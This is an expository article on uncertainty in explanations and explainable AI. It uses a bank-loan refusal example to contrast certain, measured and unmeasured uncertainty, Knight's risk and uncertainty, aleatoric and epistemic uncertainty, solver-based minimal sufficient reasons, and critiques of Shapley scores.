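# Uncertainty in explanations: certain, measured and unmeasured

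## Three kinds of explanation and where their uncertainty comes from

An explanation is an answer to why something happened or why something is so. It can be wrong, and the person relying on it usually wants to know how likely that is. Occasionally the person giving the explanation can rule out error, as when a clerk reads aloud the rule that decided a case. In other cases, a statistician has estimated the size of the possible error. For most explanations people give each other, nobody has done either. Philosophers of science, statisticians and economists have all worked on parts of this subject. More recently, so have researchers in explainable AI (XAI), who develop methods for explaining the outputs of machine-learning models, programs that learn from past cases to make predictions about new ones.

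Philosophers call the fact, event or output that needs explaining the *explanandum*, and the facts and general rules that someone offers to explain it the *explanans*. Both terms belong to the deductive-nomological model of explanation, which Carl Hempel developed from the 1940s, partly with Paul Oppenheim. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* dates the modern discussion of explanation from that model. In that model, an explanans contains general laws and statements about the particular case. An explanation also needs the claim that this explanans accounts for this explanandum.

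When a bank refuses someone a loan, the refusal is the explanandum. The explanans might be the applicant's debts and a lending rule, and the link is the claim that the debts and the rule together led to the refusal. Each of these can be wrong on its own. The debts on file may be out of date. Or the debts and the rule may both be real, but the refusal came from a failed identity check, so the explanans is true but doesn't explain the refusal.

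The explanandum, or the thing being explained, is usually the most certain part of an explanation, because people tend to ask why only about things they already accept. *Explanation as a certainty marker in persuasive dialogue* (2014) describes the certainty of the conclusion as a common test for telling an explanation from an argument, but a poor one when the explanation is itself uncertain, as some statistical explanations are. The loan example has two explananda: the refusal, which is certain because the applicant has it in writing, and the default the bank fears, which is uncertain because it may never happen.

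### One refusal, explained three ways

Suppose the bank could send the applicant any of these sentences:

- (a) "The rule refuses anyone whose debt exceeds 40% of income, and yours is 45%."
- (b) "Debt added 0.30 to your risk score, 95% interval 0.16 to 0.44."
- (c) "The model relied mainly on your debt."

Sentence (a) is a *certain explanation*, meaning that proof or direct inspection guarantees its stated claim, given stated assumptions. Here the proof is that everyone above 40% gets a refusal and this applicant is at 45%, so this applicant gets a refusal. Anyone with access to the rule and the file can check it. The assumptions are that this rule was in force, that the software applied it, and that the figures in the file are correct.

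Sentence (b) has *measured uncertainty*, which is uncertainty expressed as a number, range or distribution obtained by a stated procedure. The sentence is a feature attribution, an explanation that gives each input a score for its contribution to a model's output. The best estimate is 0.30, and the interval extends 0.14 on either side. An analyst might get such an interval by repeating the explanation procedure many times and recording the spread. If the procedure is sound, intervals made this way contain the true value in about 95 cases out of 100, a property statisticians call coverage. The whole interval lies above zero, so the measurement supports the claim that debt raised the score, but the increase could be 0.20 or 0.40. The bank's sentence doesn't state the procedure, so the applicant cannot tell which errors the interval accounts for.

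Sentence (c) has *unmeasured uncertainty*, which is uncertainty with no number attached, whether or not anyone has noticed it. "Mainly" could mean 51% of the score or 95% of it. The same software could be behind (b) and (c), since an employee who wants to spare the applicant the figures can turn (b) into (c) by leaving them out. But (c) looks much more like (a), because both are short and unhedged, so an applicant who receives (c) has little reason to trust it less than (a).

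The literature mostly calls measured and unmeasured uncertainty "quantified" and "unquantified", and does not set out the threefold division in these words. *Explainable AI (XAI)* (2021), a survey of earlier surveys, comes close to describing the unmeasured kind when it notes that some popular methods give explanations "without measuring the uncertainty" in them. Its examples are permutation feature importance, which scrambles one input and records how much worse the model then performs, and Shapley values, which divide a prediction among the inputs. The certain kind gets less attention. *Understanding Uncertainties in Explainable AI*, a research review by Förster, Hagn and colleagues (2026), even states that AI predictions are "never provably correct". That is true of predictions, such as the prediction that this applicant would have defaulted, but it does not apply to (a), because anyone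 can prove that a 40% rule refuses a 45% applicant.

### Uncertainty about the prediction and uncertainty about the explanation

Suppose the bank also says, "You are 70% likely to default." The 70% concerns the applicant's future, while the interval in (b) concerns the reason for the score, though a reader may easily take the 70% as a measure of how good the explanation is. Either the prediction or the explanation can be precise when the other is poor. A bank that settled borderline cases by tossing a coin could explain a refusal with complete certainty (the coin fell tails, and tails means no), though nobody could have predicted it. A model could also forecast default very accurately while the bank's account of how it did so was wrong.

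Some of the confusion arises because people use the same words to explain two different things. *Defining Explanation in Probabilistic Systems* (2013) separates the explanation of a belief from the explanation of an observed fact. Someone who thinks it is raining can justify the belief by pointing to wet grass. But if they then see the rain and ask why it is raining, wet grass doesn't explain it. Similarly, a missed phone bill may give a bank an excellent reason to expect a borrower to default, yet have nothing to do with why the borrower later defaults.

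Textbook vocabulary does not help much here. *Properties of Explanations*, a section of a textbook on interpretable machine learning, uses "certainty" to mean whether an explanation reflects the model's confidence in its own prediction. It uses "fidelity" for how well the explanation matches the model, and "stability" for how much the explanation changes between similar cases. *Uncertainty in XAI* (Chiaburu, Haußer and Bießmann, 2024) also distinguishes the uncertainty of an explanation from an explanation of uncertainty, which could, for example, describe why the model is unsure about one applicant and sure about the next.

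The term "uncertainty-aware" explanation is now used broadly. For *Concerning Uncertainty*, a survey published in March 2026, Löfström, Löfström and colleagues searched two databases for research on such explanations up to April 2025 and narrowed 184 papers to 46. They found that some methods report the model's confidence alongside its prediction, as with the 70%, while others use uncertainty to qualify or constrain an explanation, or to test whether it is stable. They report no agreement on what an uncertainty-aware explanation is. For instance, they find it unclear whether a chart of an input's value together with its variance should count. The survey also excludes unmeasured uncertainty by design, because it admitted borderline papers only if they built quantified uncertainty into the explanation itself.

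Leaving the model's confidence out of an explanation can also mislead. The attribution method LIME makes many slightly altered copies of a case, runs the model on them and fits a simple formula to the results. As *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025) points out, LIME uses the model's single best prediction and ignores how unsure the model was. An applicant the model was very unsure about would get a list of reasons that looks as definite as anyone else's.

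### Explanations of mixed kind

Few explanations belong to one kind throughout. The bank's three sentences break up like this:

| Part of the explanation | Kind |
|---|---|
| (a) 45% is over 40%, so the rule refuses | Certain |
| (a) The applicant's debt really is 45% of income | Unmeasured, unless the bank has audited its records |
| (b) Debt contributed about 0.30 | Measured, for the variation that the procedure examined |
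| (b) The attribution method reports what the model in fact used | Unmeasured |
| (c) Debt was one of the model's inputs | Certain, by inspection of the input list |
| (c) Debt counted for more than anything else | Unmeasured |

An error in the second row can overturn the conclusion in the first. Suppose the file lists debts of 18,000 and an income of 40,000, a ratio of 45%. If the bank overlooked 5,000 of freelance income, the true ratio is 18,000 to 45,000, or exactly 40%, and the rule does not require a refusal. The deduction in (a) is valid but starts from a wrong income figure, so an applicant who wants to contest the decision should check the file rather than the logic.

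The fourth row concerns faithfulness, or how well an explanation reports what produced a system's output. A method can return 0.30 on every run, with a very narrow interval, and still describe something other than what the model did.

### What the unmeasured kind contains

Some uncertainty is unmeasured only because nobody has tried to measure it. For an explanation like (c), measuring it may be easy. With many attribution methods, the bank could run the software on the same applicant fifty times and see whether debt comes first each time. *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* cites work by Slack and colleagues, who found that LIME's scores depend so strongly on random noise and the number of altered copies that the ranking of the inputs can change. Förster and colleagues found that most widely used methods give only a point estimate, a single number with no range around it.

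No known method can measure some other doubts. The bank's model uses debt, income and payment history. These may be the wrong inputs, or a new bankruptcy law may change who defaults and why. *The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) calls this ontological uncertainty and contrasts it with uncertainty about quantities inside an accepted frame. Statisticians use the term model-structure uncertainty, and policy analysts use deep uncertainty. More data about debt and income will make the estimates within the frame more precise but will not show what the frame omits. What counts as unmeasurable changes over time. *But Are You Sure?* (Marx, Park and colleagues, 2023) proposed a way to put an interval on each attribution score that allows for other plausible models. People using a single model had usually left this source of error unmeasured.

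The remaining part consists of errors that nobody has noticed. For example, the bank's records might count a joint mortgage twice, once for each partner, without anyone at the bank suspecting it. The applicant's letter would still give 45%, and the interval in (b) would still be 0.16 to 0.44, because the analyst computed it from the same records. If an auditor then found the fault and counted the double entries in a sample of 200 files, the bank would have a measured error rate.

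### Knight's distinction between risk and uncertainty

The economist Knight (1921) drew the best-known distinction between measurable and unmeasurable uncertainty in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*. He wanted to explain why some businesses make a profit when competition ought to push prices down to costs. His answer depended on an ambiguity in the word "risk", which sometimes means "a quantity susceptible of measurement" and sometimes does not. He kept "risk" for what can be measured and used "uncertainty" for what cannot.

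One of Knight's examples was champagne production. Some bottles burst, and no producer knows which ones will, but the proportion is nearly constant, so the producer treats the loss as a fixed cost and adds it to the price. Fire insurance does the same by pooling the risks of many owners who have only one building each. Grouping many cases turns an unpredictable loss into a predictable expense, so Knight thought that a measurable uncertainty was in effect no uncertainty at all. He contrasted this with a manufacturer deciding whether to enlarge a factory, a decision so unlike others that there is no set of similar cases to count.

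Knight distinguished three kinds of probability judgement. An a priori probability comes from calculation, as with a perfect die. A statistical probability comes from counting cases, as with fires. The third kind is an estimate, made when there is no valid basis for grouping cases. He thought judgements could fall anywhere between a uniform group of insurance cases and a wholly unique judgement, and doubted that either extreme ever occurs in practice.

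The bank's 70% is a statistical probability in this scheme, and it means more to the bank than to the applicant. The bank has thousands of borrowers, so it can absorb defaults as a cost of doing business. The applicant has only one application, which was refused, so there are no other outcomes to average over.

Knight's distinction between risk and uncertainty partly overlaps with the distinction between measured and unmeasured uncertainty, but his depends on what could be measured rather than on what has been. The error in (c) will often be a risk in Knight's sense, one that fifty runs of the software would reveal, but it stays unmeasured until someone does the runs. Uncertainty can also be measured without being a risk in Knight's sense. Knight insisted that people in business estimate how reliable their own estimates are, and that the result has the form of a probability, a fraction between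 nought and one, but he denied that it was a probability in any objective sense. If a bank has a written procedure for asking its loan officers how sure they are, their answers count as measured uncertainty because they are numbers from a stated procedure, although Knight would still have classed them as uncertainty rather than risk. Whether every uncertainty can be given such a number is still disputed.

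### Chance and lack of knowledge

Statisticians and machine-learning researchers more often use the terms *aleatoric* and *epistemic* uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from chance variation, which more knowledge of the same kind would not remove. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge, so more evidence could reduce it.

Suppose the bank has records of 200 past borrowers just like the applicant, and 140 of them defaulted, which gives the 70%. With so few cases, the underlying rate might be anywhere from about 64% to 76%. With 20,000 cases and the same proportion, the range would shrink to between 69.4% and 70.6%. This uncertainty about the rate is epistemic, and more data can nearly eliminate it. But the bank still could not tell from the records whether this particular applicant would default.

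*Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) distinguishes uncertainty about a model's quantities, such as the default rate, from uncertainty about a future outcome, such as this default. A standard formula of Bayesian statistics, which treats unknown quantities as having probabilities, connects the two:

p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, θ) p(θ | D) dθ

Here y is the outcome, x the applicant's details, D the past data and θ the unknown settings of the model. The term p(y | x, θ) is the chance of default if the settings were known exactly, and represents the aleatoric part. The term p(θ | D) describes how unsure we still are about the settings after seeing the data, and represents the epistemic part. Because the formula averages over the settings, a single "70%" doesn't show how much the bank's models disagree. Two equally credible models produce that figure if both give 70%, but also if one gives 50% and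 the other 90%.

Researchers try to recover the two parts from the averaged prediction. A common method uses entropy, a measure of unpredictability in bits. It takes the entropy of the averaged prediction as the total, the average entropy of the separate models as the aleatoric part, and the difference between them as the epistemic part. For the models at 50% and 90%, the total is 0.88 bits, of which 0.73 count as aleatoric and 0.15 as epistemic. These figures may not match their labels, however. *Position* (2025), a paper on uncertainty in language-model agents, reports experiments in which the aleatoric figure was about as good as the epistemic one at flagging unfamiliar inputs, which the epistemic figure is meant to detect. The two also did about equally well at predicting disagreement among human labellers, which ought to count as aleatoric uncertainty. The paper concludes that nobody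 can split the two exactly.

Another difficulty is that the boundary between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty depends on the model. A coin toss is the standard example of chance, but *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) points out that someone who knew the coin's full physical state could predict the result better than chance, and the aleatoric uncertainty would then have become epistemic. A century earlier, Knight wrote that if nature is uniform, identical dice thrown identically will fall the same way, but he preferred to believe that the result of a throw is really indeterminate. Recent writers mostly avoid the question of whether anything is really indeterminate. *The frame problem in quantitative practice* treats the distinction as a decision about where the analyst stops refining the model.

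A bank makes that decision whenever it chooses which facts to record. If it starts to record how secure each applicant's job is, some outcomes that looked like luck among borrowers with identical records become predictable. *Uncertainty Quantification as a Principled Foundation for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) explains that a new input can separate cases that used to overlap, but a model with more inputs needs more data, so aleatoric uncertainty often falls while epistemic uncertainty rises.

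Neither term settles whether anyone has measured anything, as the loan shows:

| | Measured | Unmeasured |
|---|---|---|
| Aleatoric | The 70–30 split among similar past borrowers | Monthly swings in a freelancer's income, where the bank keeps one figure |
| Epistemic | The range of 64% to 76% that comes from having only 200 cases | Whether the model has the right form |

Measuring the freelancer's income over two years would quantify the swings but not reduce them. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) argues more generally that two terms are too few for the many different ideas researchers want to express. Practice in XAI partly supports this. Löfström and colleagues coded 19 of the 46 papers as dealing with both types, 13 with epistemic uncertainty only and 4 with aleatoric only. The other 10 leave the type unclear or unspecified.

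### Where the uncertainty comes in

It is often more useful to ask where an error could have got in. In *A Taxonomy for Uncertainty-Aware Explainable AI*, Förster, Hagn and colleagues (2025) name four sources of uncertainty: the data, the AI model, the explanation method and the human who reads the result. They divide these into 38 subcategories, from missing values to the reader's attitude to risk. They call the taxonomy preliminary because they have finished three of five planned rounds of work and have yet to hold interviews and focus groups with outside experts. The same four sources apply to explanations that involve no computer. For example, a doctor who explains a patient's fatigue by anaemia depends on the blood test, general medical knowledge, the reasoning that connects them, and what the patient understands by "anaemia".

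**Data.** The applicant's debt figure may be inaccurate, out of date or missing, and a bank that fills the gap with a typical value may add another error. Because an attribution score depends on a measured input, an uncertain measurement makes the score uncertain too. *Show or Suppress?* (Wang, Zhang and Lim, 2021) tries two remedies, showing the reader the resulting uncertainty in each score and shifting weight from uncertain inputs to others. Löfström and colleagues class measurement error, along with real-world randomness, as aleatoric uncertainty, which cannot be reduced. That classification suits a noisy sensor better than a debt record, which a clerk can check by phone.

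**The model or general law.** Chiaburu and colleagues describe the error in a learned model as two gaps. The best model in the family the designers chose to search, h\*, may fall short of an ideal predictor, f\*, which would always give the right answer. The model produced by training on limited data, ĥ, may in turn fall short of h\*. The second gap closes as the data grow, but the first does not, and analysts often deal with it by assuming that the family contains f\*. General laws outside computing have the same weakness. Knight remarked that even the laws of physics never hold exactly in a particular case, because they leave out some of what is present, and that physicists succeed because they know how to allow for the omission.

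How much a model's errors about the world matter depends on what is being explained. They don't matter if the applicant asks why the bank's model gave a high score, because that question is about the model, errors included, but they matter a great deal if she asks why people in her position default. Marx and colleagues warn that an analyst can slide from the first question to the second by picking the one model that fits best and treating explanations of it as true of the data in general. To illustrate this, they used models that recognise handwritten digits and measured the gap between the largest and smallest plausible attribution for each pixel of an image of a 2. The gap narrowed as the number of training examples grew. With few examples, an explanation could be exactly right about one model but a poor guide to which features make an image a 2.

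**The explanation method.** LIME and SHAP (a widely used method based on Shapley values) both approximate the model they explain, and their results depend on how they sample and on settings the analyst chooses. Different methods can also disagree about the same prediction. Chiaburu and colleagues separate the uncertainty due to the input, the model and the explainer by changing one of them at a time. In one demonstration, they masked random pixels in a photograph of a wild bee, in steps until three quarters were gone, and computed a new attribution map for each of the 150 versions. The maps varied widely. In another, they kept a photograph of a different bee species unchanged and ran the model 500 times with random parts of the model switched off. The important regions stayed much the same. These results show that an explanation can be stable under one kind of change, and that this is no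 evidence about its stability under the others. They do not show which source of uncertainty is larger in general, because the two demonstrations used different images.

**The reader.** An applicant may not know what a risk score is, or may read "95% interval" as a 95% chance of default. Förster and colleagues distinguish between the uncertainty people already have, for example because they know little about the subject, and the uncertainty that arises from working with the system. They note that most research treats the human as an oracle whose corrections are always right. Even an explanation that is itself certain can be unclear to its reader. Sentence (a), for example, is ambiguous to anyone who doesn't know whether "debt" includes the mortgage.

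The 2026 review by Förster and colleagues began with 923 papers and examined 92 of them. Its main finding is that researchers have mostly studied the four sources in isolation, with very little work on how an error from one affects the rest. In (b), for example, suppose the interval of 0.16 to 0.44 covers only the randomness of the explanation method, and that retraining the model on other data would add an error of the same size. If the two errors are independent, the combined interval runs from about 0.10 to 0.50. If they rise and fall together, it runs from 0.02 to 0.58, and the applicant can barely conclude that her debt mattered.

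## Explanations that are certain, and what their certainty covers

In the deductive-nomological model, an explanation is a kind of proof. Hempel and Oppenheim (1948), in *Studies in the Logic of Explanation*, set four conditions. The explanandum (the statement of what is being explained) must follow logically from the explanans (the statements that explain it). The explanans must contain general laws that the deduction needs. It must also be testable by experiment or observation, at least in principle, and every sentence in it must be true.

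Their opening example is a mercury thermometer plunged into hot water. The column drops briefly and then rises quickly. The heat reaches the glass first, so the tube widens and the mercury sinks. Then the heat reaches the mercury, which expands much more than glass. The drop and the rise both follow from the laws of expansion and the facts about the tube and the water, so anyone who accepts those premises has to accept the conclusion.

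Hempel and Oppenheim considered requiring only that the explanans be well confirmed. They decided against it because a correct explanation would then stop being correct when the evidence turned against it. They preferred to say that such an explanation had never been correct, although people once had good reason to believe it. So, as with the bank's 40% rule, logic settles only whether the conclusion follows, while the laws and the facts rest on evidence. Logic can settle even that only when the laws are deterministic (Hempel dealt with statistical laws later).

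A valid deduction from true premises can also fail to explain anything. The standard counterexample is a flagpole and its shadow. If a pole is 10 metres high and the sun is at 45 degrees, the laws of light imply a shadow 10 metres long, and the pole's height explains the shadow's length. We can also use the same laws to deduce the pole's height from the shadow's length and the sun's angle. That argument meets all four conditions, yet nobody thinks the shadow explains the pole's height. The deduction works in both directions, but the philosopher Wesley Salmon's diagnosis, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports it, is that causation runs only from the pole to the shadow.

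Salmon also pointed out that an unnecessary premise does no harm in a proof but ruins an explanation. The premises "no man who takes birth control pills gets pregnant" and "Jones is a man who takes them" imply that Jones will not get pregnant, but the pills have nothing to do with it. Research on classifiers, which are models that sort cases into classes, offers a remedy, which is to drop every premise the conclusion doesn't need.

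### Reading the reason off a simple model

For a machine-learning model, the program can take the place of the laws. Nobody has to discover it by experiment, and its output follows from its inputs by computation. If the program is simple enough, a person can read the explanation directly from it. *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva, 2018) names two such types of model, decision trees and decision sets (collections of if-then rules).

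Suppose a bank's model refuses anyone with at least two of three warning signs: a missed payment, high debt and a recent change of job. Written as a decision tree, the model might check for a missed payment first, then for high debt, and check for a job change only if exactly one of those two signs is present. If an applicant has a missed payment and high debt, the model refuses them after two checks, and those two checks are the explanation.

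Even an explanation read off a decision tree can include an irrelevant condition. If the tree checks all three conditions before refusing an applicant, the explanation is "no missed payment, high debt, new job". These facts are true and together guarantee the refusal, but the clean payment record is irrelevant, like Jones's pills, because high debt and a new job are enough to guarantee the refusal without it.

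*Uncertainty Quantification as a Principled Foundation for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* cautions that although models that are transparent by design yield reliable explanations, often only AI experts can follow them. A decision tree with thousands of branches, for example, can be inspected but is hard to understand.

### Minimal sufficient reasons

For models that nobody can read, researchers look for a *minimal sufficient reason*, also called an abductive explanation. This is a set of the applicant's input values that forces the output whatever the other inputs are, and from which no value can go without losing that guarantee. A set S of inputs is sufficient for the output f(x) if

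for every x′ in D: if x′ᵢ = xᵢ for all i in S, then f(x′) = f(x)

Here x is the actual case, and D is the domain, the set of inputs the analyst considers possible. In *Bound Propagation meets Constraint Simplification* (2026), for example, D contains the inputs whose values each lie between a stated lower and upper limit.

Ignatiev and colleagues find such a set by deletion. The algorithm starts from all the input values and tries to drop them one at a time. Each time, a solver searches for a possible case that keeps the remaining values but gets a different output. If the solver proves that no such case exists, the value was unnecessary and the algorithm drops it for good. If the solver finds one, the value stays. For an applicant with all three warning signs, a run might go like this:

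| Value on trial | Values still fixed | What the solver finds | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payment | High debt, new job | No such applicant gets the loan | Drop |
| High debt | New job | An applicant with only a new job gets the loan | Keep |
| New job | High debt | An applicant with only high debt gets the loan | Keep |

The result is "high debt and a new job". Finding it took three calls to the solver, one per input value. The number of calls grows only in proportion to the number of inputs, so the running time depends mainly on how much work each call requires.

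*On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations* (2019) stresses that the solver also needs the model written out as a set of constraints, not just the ability to run it. The bank can supply that, but an applicant or outside auditor who can only submit test cases usually cannot.

A minimal reason can be larger than the smallest one. Suppose the bank changes its rule to refuse anyone who has missed a payment, or who has both high debt and a new job. For our applicant, "missed payment" is a minimal reason with one value, and "high debt and a new job" is a minimal reason with two. The deletion algorithm may return either, depending on which value it tries first. Finding the smallest reason is much harder. According to Ignatiev and colleagues, the number of solver calls grows exponentially in the worst case, so in practice researchers mostly settle for a minimal reason.

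### Several certain explanations of one refusal

Under the original two-of-three rule, any two signs guarantee a refusal, but one alone does not. The applicant with all three signs therefore has three minimal reasons, each of them certain: a missed payment and high debt, a missed payment and a new job, or high debt and a new job. If the bank sends her "high debt and a new job", it is only because the algorithm tried removing the missed payment first.

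This matters if she wants to act on the letter. She might pay off her debt, reapply and get another refusal, now because of the missed payment and the job. To get the loan, she has to break all three reasons, which means removing two signs. She can't learn this from any one of the three explanations, but she could work it out from all of them, because any set of changes that overturns the decision must alter at least one sign in every minimal reason.

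The bank could also describe the rule without referring to this applicant. *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) distinguishes explanations of one case from *global* ones, which hold for a whole class. "Any applicant with high debt and a new job gets a refusal" is a global explanation, and together with the other two like it, it covers every condition for refusal. The full list is only three short sentences for these three yes-or-no inputs, but with hundreds of inputs it can be far too long to read.

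### How far exact methods scale

Most neural networks in this research consist of units called ReLUs, which pass a positive number on unchanged and turn a negative one into zero. To prove something about every possible input, a solver may have to consider both cases for each unit. Twenty units have about a million combinations, and each extra unit doubles the number. Solvers avoid most of this work by ruling out groups of combinations at once, but in the worst case the work still grows exponentially with the number of units.

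De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2025), in *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, put the practical limit for minimal reasons at networks of 20 to 60 ReLUs. They also tried a network with about 230,000, giving the solver at most 60 seconds per question. On images of handwritten digits, the standard procedure took about four hours per image and returned 452 of the 784 pixels. On small colour photographs it took just over seven hours. In neither case did the solver find a single counterexample. Every pixel in the explanation was there because the solver had run out of time, and some of them may well have been unnecessary. (They averaged these figures over only three images from each collection.)

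With a time limit, the 452 pixels still force the output, because the algorithm drops a pixel only after a proof, but nobody knows whether the set is minimal. De Palma and colleagues therefore sort the inputs into those that the solver proved irrelevant, those for which it found a counterexample, and "unknowns". They let the unknowns vary in later questions, which makes counterexamples easier to find. On the digits, this version took about 74 minutes per image and left 249 pixels unknown, but found counterexamples for 207. Even apart from the speed, this seems the better report because it separates what the solver established from what it didn't.

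Another approach gives up exactness in a controlled way. *FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) computes pessimistic bounds on a network's outputs. If the decision holds in the worst case that the bounds allow, it also holds for the actual network, so the method can drop many inputs together instead of checking them one by one. The bounds may be too loose to prove that an unneeded input can be dropped, and then the explanation keeps it. On one traffic-sign network, the method took 7.4 seconds and returned 322 inputs on average, while the leading exact method took 185 seconds and returned 338. The faster method's sets were smaller on average even though, unlike the exact method's, they were not guaranteed to be minimal.

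Boumazouza and colleagues also ran their method on a compact residual network, a deeper design on which exact methods consistently ran out of time or memory. The main search took about 32 minutes per image, and the full procedure certified an average of 241 of 1,024 pixels as irrelevant, leaving more than three quarters of the picture as the "reason". The guarantee is also narrower than the definition above suggests, because it covers only changes of up to 2 parts in 255 of the colour scale to each irrelevant pixel. The explanation is therefore certain only for images that a viewer could hardly tell from the original. Such limits are common in work on images, because without them a reason would often have to include nearly every pixel.

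These are all small networks by current standards. *Space Explanations of Neural Network Classification* (2025) used a network with two hidden layers of 50 units for one of its scaling tests, keeping it small to reduce time-outs. Certainty is much more feasible for tabular models with a few dozen inputs, and many decisions that people want explained, including loan decisions, are based on tabular data.

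### Settling for a probability

A reason that is long or takes a lot of computation to find can be shortened if the user accepts some exceptions. A *probabilistic* sufficient reason keeps the output unchanged with at least a stated probability when the other inputs vary. In the two-of-three rule, fixing only the missed payment leaves two signs, debt and job, to vary. If these are independent and each is equally likely to be present or absent, their four combinations (both, debt only, job only, neither) are equally likely. All but the last lead to refusal, so the missed payment alone leads to refusal with probability 0.75.

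The 0.75 is exact, but it depends on an assumption about applicants as well as on the model. If only 10% of applicants have high debt and 10% have a new job, again independently, the figure for the same model and applicant falls to 1 − 0.9², or 0.19. A minimal reason requires only a list of possible inputs, but its probabilistic version also requires the probability of each one.

Larger models have too many input combinations to count, so the usual solution is to sample them. Anchors, published by Marco Ribeiro and colleagues in 2018, does this and requires only the ability to run the model. It takes a candidate rule such as "missed payment", holds that value fixed, fills in the other inputs with values from existing records, and measures how often the model's output stays the same. It starts with one-condition rules, keeps the most promising and extends them one condition at a time. It uses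 most of its samples to compare rules that score similarly. It accepts a rule when the samples give enough confidence that the probability of the output staying the same exceeds a threshold such as 0.95. Among the acceptable rules, it selects the one that applies to the most cases.

Suppose the model refuses 750 of 1,000 sampled applicants who have a missed payment. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.72 to 0.78, so the rule fails the threshold. When high debt is added to the rule, the model refuses all 1,000 sampled applicants. This is weaker than the solver's result, because 1,000 cases without an exception are still compatible, at 95% confidence, with exceptions in up to about 0.3% of cases. Only a proof can exclude them. Anchors therefore produces explanations with measured uncertainty, even when the rule it finds has no exceptions.

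The sampled cases may also be unrealistic. *On the Limits of Sufficient Explanations* (Weinbauer, Stadler and colleagues, 2026) reviews a series of studies that make this criticism of tests that remove or replace part of an input. The results depend on how the analyst fills the gaps, and the filled-in case may be unlike anything in the model's training data.

Weinbauer and colleagues' own result concerns a different obstacle, which arises when one input can contain another, as with texts and molecules. In a table with fixed columns, a sufficient reason always exists, because the complete row determines the output even if no smaller part of it does. But "great" is a positive review and "not great" is a negative one, so even the entire text of the first review does not guarantee a positive label for every text that contains it. Weinbauer and colleagues prove that a method can always give sufficient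 reasons only if no input is contained in another with a different label. Nine of the ten datasets they examined violate this condition. In one collection of molecules, 14% are contained in a molecule with the opposite label. The probabilistic version is also limited, because for some inputs no explanation method can guarantee the label with a probability above some ceiling lower than 1.

### The dispute over Shapley scores

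Minimal reasons can also be used to judge other explanations. An input is *relevant* to the decision if it appears in at least one minimal reason, and irrelevant otherwise. Joao Marques-Silva and Xuanxiang Huang have used this test to criticise Shapley scores. They built small classifiers for which the exact scores, which have no sampling error, rank irrelevant inputs above relevant ones.

The Shapley score of input i is its average effect when the inputs become known one after another, over all possible orders. In the notation of Zhu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Explanations Through Uncertainty Decomposition*, slightly adapted, it is

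φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of inputs that leaves out i, and n is the number of inputs. The value function v(S) is usually the model's average output when the inputs in S have the applicant's values and the rest vary.

A two-input example shows the problem. Suppose a bank grades risk from 0 (safest) to 4. Anyone with a guarantor gets grade 1. Without a guarantor, a homeowner gets 0 and a tenant gets 4. An applicant who owns her home and has a guarantor gets grade 1, and the only minimal reason for that grade is the guarantor. If all four combinations are equally likely, the average grade is 1.5 overall, 1 among people with a guarantor, and 0.5 among homeowners.

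| Order in which the facts become known | Effect of guarantor | Effect of home |
|---|---|---|
| Guarantor, then home | 1.5 to 1, or −0.5 | 1 to 1, or 0 |
| Home, then guarantor | 0.5 to 1, or +0.5 | 1.5 to 0.5, or −1 |
| Average (Shapley score) | 0 | −0.5 |

Having a guarantor is enough to determine the grade, but it gets a score of zero. The whole score goes to owning a home, which makes no difference to the grade of anyone with a guarantor.

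One reply is that the scores correctly divide up the difference between this applicant's grade and the average one, and were never meant to measure relevance in the critics' sense. Learning that someone owns a home does lower the grade one should expect if the guarantor is still unknown. A related reply is that the problem lies in the value function rather than in Shapley's formula. As Zhu and colleagues mention, an analyst can use the formula with other value functions. If v(S) is 1 when S forces the grade and 0 when it doesn't, the guarantor scores 1 and the home scores 0. Marques-Silva and co-workers have themselves proposed similar replacements, though checking whether a set forces the output again requires the solver and the computation that comes with it.

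Both replies seem partly right, but neither removes the main problem for users. People commonly read a score of zero as "this played no part", and with the usual value function this can be false even when the score is computed perfectly. The two methods can still agree. In the two-of-three model, all three signs are relevant, and each gets a Shapley score of one sixth.

### What a guarantee about the model leaves open

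A minimal reason explains a classifier's output, even if that output is wrong. In an example from *A unified logical framework for explanations in classifier systems* (2021), a classifier rejects an application from a woman called Alice, and the abductive explanation is that she is female and owns no property. This explanation is certain as an account of the classifier and would be strong evidence in a discrimination case, but it is not evidence that women without property are worse applicants.

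If a model estimates the height of flagpoles from their shadows, the sufficient reason for the output "10 metres" is the length of the shadow and the angle of the sun. That explains the model's estimate, but not why the flagpole is as tall as it is. Likewise, when a model infers a disease from its symptoms, a perfect explanation of the diagnosis may contain nothing about what caused the illness.

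A solver can prove the reason for a model's decision just as rigorously for an applicant unlike anyone in the bank's records as for a typical one, even though the decision itself may be less reliable. Zhu and colleagues point out that explanations of a model matter less where it had little data to learn from, and they propose withholding the explanation when epistemic uncertainty is high. A bank following this proposal would check the model's uncertainty before sending out a proof.

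The inputs may also be false, as with the overlooked freelance income that made a valid deduction start from the wrong ratio. When a decision has several minimal reasons, correcting one false input may not overturn it. If our applicant with three warning signs shows that she never missed a payment, two of her three explanations fail, but the third still justifies the refusal. She would have to disprove two signs to overturn it. If the bank sent her only one explanation, she would have to appeal to find this out.

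The last assumption is the domain D, which is the easiest to overlook because it seldom appears in the explanation itself. The solver allowed the three warning signs to occur in any combination. Suppose that in this bank's records every applicant with a missed payment also has high debt, because the bank adds the arrears and penalties to the balance. Once the analyst excludes the impossible combination of a missed payment without high debt, a missed payment is sufficient by itself. The minimal reasons are now "missed payment" and "high debt and a new job". Neither the model nor the applicant has changed, and both lists of reasons are provably correct for their own domain, so choosing between them requires knowing how the bank keeps its accounts.

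## Measuring the error in a computed explanation

When a bank's model is too large for a solver, the bank can still compute feature attributions, usually with LIME or SHAP. These scores are not proven, so the user needs to know how far off they could be. There are several ways to measure this, but each accounts for only some sources of error, so two sound 95% intervals for the same score can have very different widths.

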